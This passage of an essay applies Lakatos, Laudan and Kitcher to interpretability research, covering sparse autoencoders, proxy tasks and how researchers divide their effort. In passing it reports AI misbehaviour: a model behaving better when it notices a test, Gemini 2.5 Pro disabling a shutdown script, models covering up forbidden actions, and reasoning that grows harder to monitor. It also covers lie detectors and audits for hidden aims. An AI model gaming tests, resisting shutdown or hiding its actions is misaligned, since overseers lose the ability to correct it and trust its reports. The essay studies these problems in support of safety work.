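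One of Lakatos's examples was the chemist William Prout's 1815 hypothesis that the weight of every atom is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5 times hydrogen's. Prout's followers blamed impure samples, and chemists spent decades purifying chlorine without changing the result. In the twentieth century, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, that chemical methods can't easily separate. Prout's followers were roughly right that the samples were mixed, but the mixture was of two kinds of chlorine rather than chlorine and other substances.

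For SAEs, the hard core is the claim that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions. Researchers have mostly changed the protective belt, which includes the encoder, the penalty, the dictionary size and the labels.

| Variant | Problem it addressed | What changed | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated (2024) | The penalty makes strengths too low | One part decides which latents are on, another how strongly | None about the model |
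| TopK (2024) | The same, and a penalty that is hard to tune | Only the k strongest latents stay on | Error falls predictably as dictionaries grow |
| JumpReLU (2024) | Low strengths | Each latent has its own threshold | None about the model |
| BatchTopK (2024) | Simple and complex inputs get equally many latents | The limit applies to the average over a batch | None about the model |
| Matryoshka (2025) | Splitting and absorption | Small dictionaries inside the large one must also work alone | Latents should be better for editing single concepts |
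| Turn-averaged (2026) | Too many readings in each transcript | One set of readings covers a whole turn of conversation | None so far |

Most of these repairs reduced the problem they were meant to reduce, but that isn't enough to meet Lakatos's standard. The TopK result is a real regularity, but it concerns SAEs, not the models they describe. Matryoshka SAEs come closest to meeting the standard. They were designed to reduce absorption and reportedly also did better at erasing chosen concepts, though Chanin later found that the standard scores for this kind of task were unreliable.

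For much of this period researchers judged new SAE designs by how well they rebuilt activations with a given number of latents. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that good scores meant little. Bushnaq estimated that a model running on an SAE's version of its activations usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. The Google DeepMind team that designed the Gated and JumpReLU variants came to a similar view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they had no way to tell from a lower reconstruction error what SAEs could do.

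The hard core has a better record than the belt. Researchers using an SAE found latents that show whether a model recognises a person or thing it has been asked about. They weren't looking for anything related to refusal, yet changing these latents affected whether the model said it didn't know. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that a latent's connections to later parts of a model predict whether amplifying it will change the model's behaviour. The result is preliminary, but it is the kind of prediction Lakatos wanted, because it uses a description of a network to predict what the network will do.

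The record is mixed, because these successes sit alongside a failed prediction that probes built on SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar prompts. Lakatos's test sets no deadline for a programme to improve, and Prout's hypothesis looked degenerate for most of a century. Lakatos accepted that people may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they are honest about its record. That standard is reasonable, but it doesn't help researchers decide what to work on.

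### Working on a theory without accepting it

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, two decisions that Kuhn and Lakatos tended to treat as one. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems with the fewest difficulties, but may reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster, even if it has solved few so far. Early supporters of Galileo's physics, for example, had good reason to work on it before it could explain as much as Aristotle's did.

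This makes the argument about SAEs somewhat less heated. A researcher can keep using them to look for unexpected concepts, where their record is best, while also working on parameter decomposition. Neither requires believing that concepts are directions or that mechanisms are the basic units.

One weakness of Laudan's advice is that young programmes nearly always seem to be progressing fast, because their supporters start with easy problems and critics need time to set up difficult ones. SAEs seemed to be progressing fast in 2023 and 2024, as did the work on neurons in late 2026, when Cammarata's essay was a few weeks old and already influential. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman, the head of OpenAI, took a particular interest in it during talks about buying or working with Goodfire. A better guide is how fast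 a programme solves problems that its critics chose.

### Measuring progress on proxy tasks

Nanda and colleagues, who advocate "pragmatic interpretability", responded to the disappointing results by giving up the aim of completely reverse-engineering a network. They now judge methods by their performance on "proxy tasks", which stand in for a real goal such as catching a model that is hiding its intentions. They try the simplest methods first and aim to know within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

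Their main example, which Nanda also used to open the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour fell to zero in the usual tests, but the model had also become better at noticing that it was in a test. When Jack Lindsey's team found a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs, after years of work, did no better at this than a simple steering direction.

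In a second case, researchers explained a model's behaviour without needing access to its internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, which looked like an attempt to survive. The model's written reasoning showed confusion about which instruction took priority. When the team stated plainly that shutting down came first, the model always complied.

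Neither result depends on a theory of how networks store concepts, but the first leaves another explanation open. The direction that Lindsey's team subtracted might have been mixed with something related to bad behaviour, in which case removing both could have caused some of the 8 per cent. Nanda and colleagues think this is unlikely but say that researchers have to check for it, which would again raise the question of what a direction means.

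Proxy tasks can also mislead because people get good at the task and forget the goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now", which would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss every careful liar. They also point out that in the audit for a model's hidden aim, the training data contained obviously suspicious documents, so some teams could succeed with little more than a clever search. They recommend continuing to ask how someone could do well on the task without advancing the goal, and replacing the task when that happens, but this works only for failures that somebody thinks of.

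Critics of the approach argue more broadly that people who make the most important discoveries can't say in advance what those discoveries will be good for. Newton and Darwin could hardly have listed the uses of their theories beforehand, especially uses within ten years. Defenders answer that most progress comes in small steps. Nanda and colleagues grant that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think the field already has more such researchers than it needs, because curious people choose to become researchers. They admit that they can't easily tell whether this is true.

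According to Nanda and colleagues, the members of Lindsey's team follow their curiosity about a striking behaviour until they understand it, and use a measurable task mainly to check the answer at the end. The steering result that Nanda's team admires came from this approach, so it is weak evidence for letting proxy tasks guide every step.

### Why Anthropic's team changed direction

For years Anthropic's interpretability team pursued the most ambitious programme in the field, to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying what models do at other levels of description.

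One of the team's reasons is that safety teams have relied on the simplest method, reading what a model writes while it reasons, and it is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

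These reasons concern what people need now, not whether complete decomposition is possible. They also make the problem of foundations more pressing. The Gemini case was easy because the model wrote down its confusion. If later models don't, a team will have to rely on interpretations like the one given to the "guilt" latent, with less written reasoning to compare them with.

### Looking for foundations, or giving up on them

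Some researchers think the field should stop and make its assumptions precise. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) calls for a formal treatment of interpretability's core assumptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* looks for a foundation in statistics instead. Its comparison with brain imaging supports that choice, because brain researchers could correct many of the faults in their methods without first having a theory of how the brain works. Those faults included false positives like the dead salmon's, and different groups could reach different results from the same data.

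Statistics can't guarantee that there is anything to find. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue that interpretability can succeed only if a "principle of explanatory optimism" holds, roughly that people can understand the explanations of what networks do. This assumption is more basic than linearity or superposition. If it is false, even improved methods based on SAEs, neurons or parameter components will eventually fail, and the failures will look like faults in the tools.

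In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the optimism is misplaced because large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and nobody should expect to compress one into an explanation short enough for a person to follow. They would rather start from large-scale patterns in a model's activations and behaviour. The steering direction for test awareness supports this approach, since Lindsey's team found it useful without knowing which parts of the model produce it.

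Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with the weather also counts somewhat against them. Forecasters don't follow individual molecules, but their computers solve the equations of moving air, which lets them predict storms unlike those on record. A pattern that nobody can explain is reliable only where people have already tested it. Chris Potts was unimpressed by Cammarata's essay but has defended interpretability research against sceptics. Hendrycks and Hiscott have a strong case against complete explanations, but a weaker one against partial explanations, which are all that most safety teams need.

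### Deciding what to work on

The best place to start is with how much harm a mistake would do. An error rate of 5 per cent does little harm if researchers use a latent only to pick transcripts to read, but it may be far too high if a company uses the latent to decide whether to release a model. Improving the tool might lower the error rate, but only if the remaining errors come from the tool and not from an assumption that every version shares.

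A team can choose between improving a tool and replacing its foundations by sorting the tool's failures according to the assumption that would explain each one. Scattered failures suggest ordinary faults, but repeated failures that trace back to one assumption and survive several repairs suggest that the assumption should be replaced. For SAEs, absorption and much of the splitting point to the sparsity penalty, which rewards short descriptions whether or not the network uses them. Few failures point to linearity, because linear probes succeeded on many of the tasks where SAEs did badly. On this evidence, replacing the sparse dictionary is more urgent than replacing the idea that many concepts are directions.

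A replacement is worth pursuing before it can explain why the old tool worked as well as it did, but it also has to explain this before researchers accept it. Einstein's theory gives almost the same answers as Newton's for most planets, and air thermometers agree with mercury ones at ordinary temperatures. Someone who thinks neurons are the right units should explain why Bricken and colleagues' SAE found a latent for Arabic script when no single neuron matched it. Someone who prefers parameter components should explain why adding an SAE direction can change what a model does. Sharkey begins to answer this by describing a feature as whatever in the input sets off a particular mechanism, so adding the feature's direction would set off the mechanism too.

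These judgements leave open how many people should do each kind of work. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed that a field can do better if some of its members work on the less likely theory. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that better tools are the right approach, 30 per cent that a new foundation is, and 10 per cent that neither is. Suppose also that n people working on the right approach succeed with probability 1 − e^(−n/20).

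| How 100 researchers divide | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|
| All on better tools | 60% |
| 57 on tools, 43 on foundations | 83% |
| All on foundations | 30% |

If every researcher picked the likelier approach, they would all join the first group, and the field would lose 23 percentage points. The last few dozen people add almost nothing there, because the others have already done most of what can be done. Even if foundational work needed five times as many people for the same chance of success, the best division would still put 45 of the 100 on it. But the calculation leaves out deadlines. If a foundation can't be ready before the systems it is meant to make safe, it has no chance of helping, however many people work on it.

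Reliable figures are hard to find. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on a group of projects that includes pragmatic interpretability and audits for hidden aims. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Monitoring concepts* estimated that 50 to 100 worked on monitors that use little compute to flag hidden misalignment.

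The best split in Kitcher's kind of calculation also depends on the size of the group. With the same chances as before, a field of 13 people or fewer should put everyone on better tools, because both approaches still need people and each person adds more to the likelier one. A single laboratory's team is often about that size, so it can sensibly specialise if researchers elsewhere cover the other approach. But Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams have both moved towards near-term uses, and if other groups follow for the same good reasons, very few people will be left to test whether the tools' assumptions are right.
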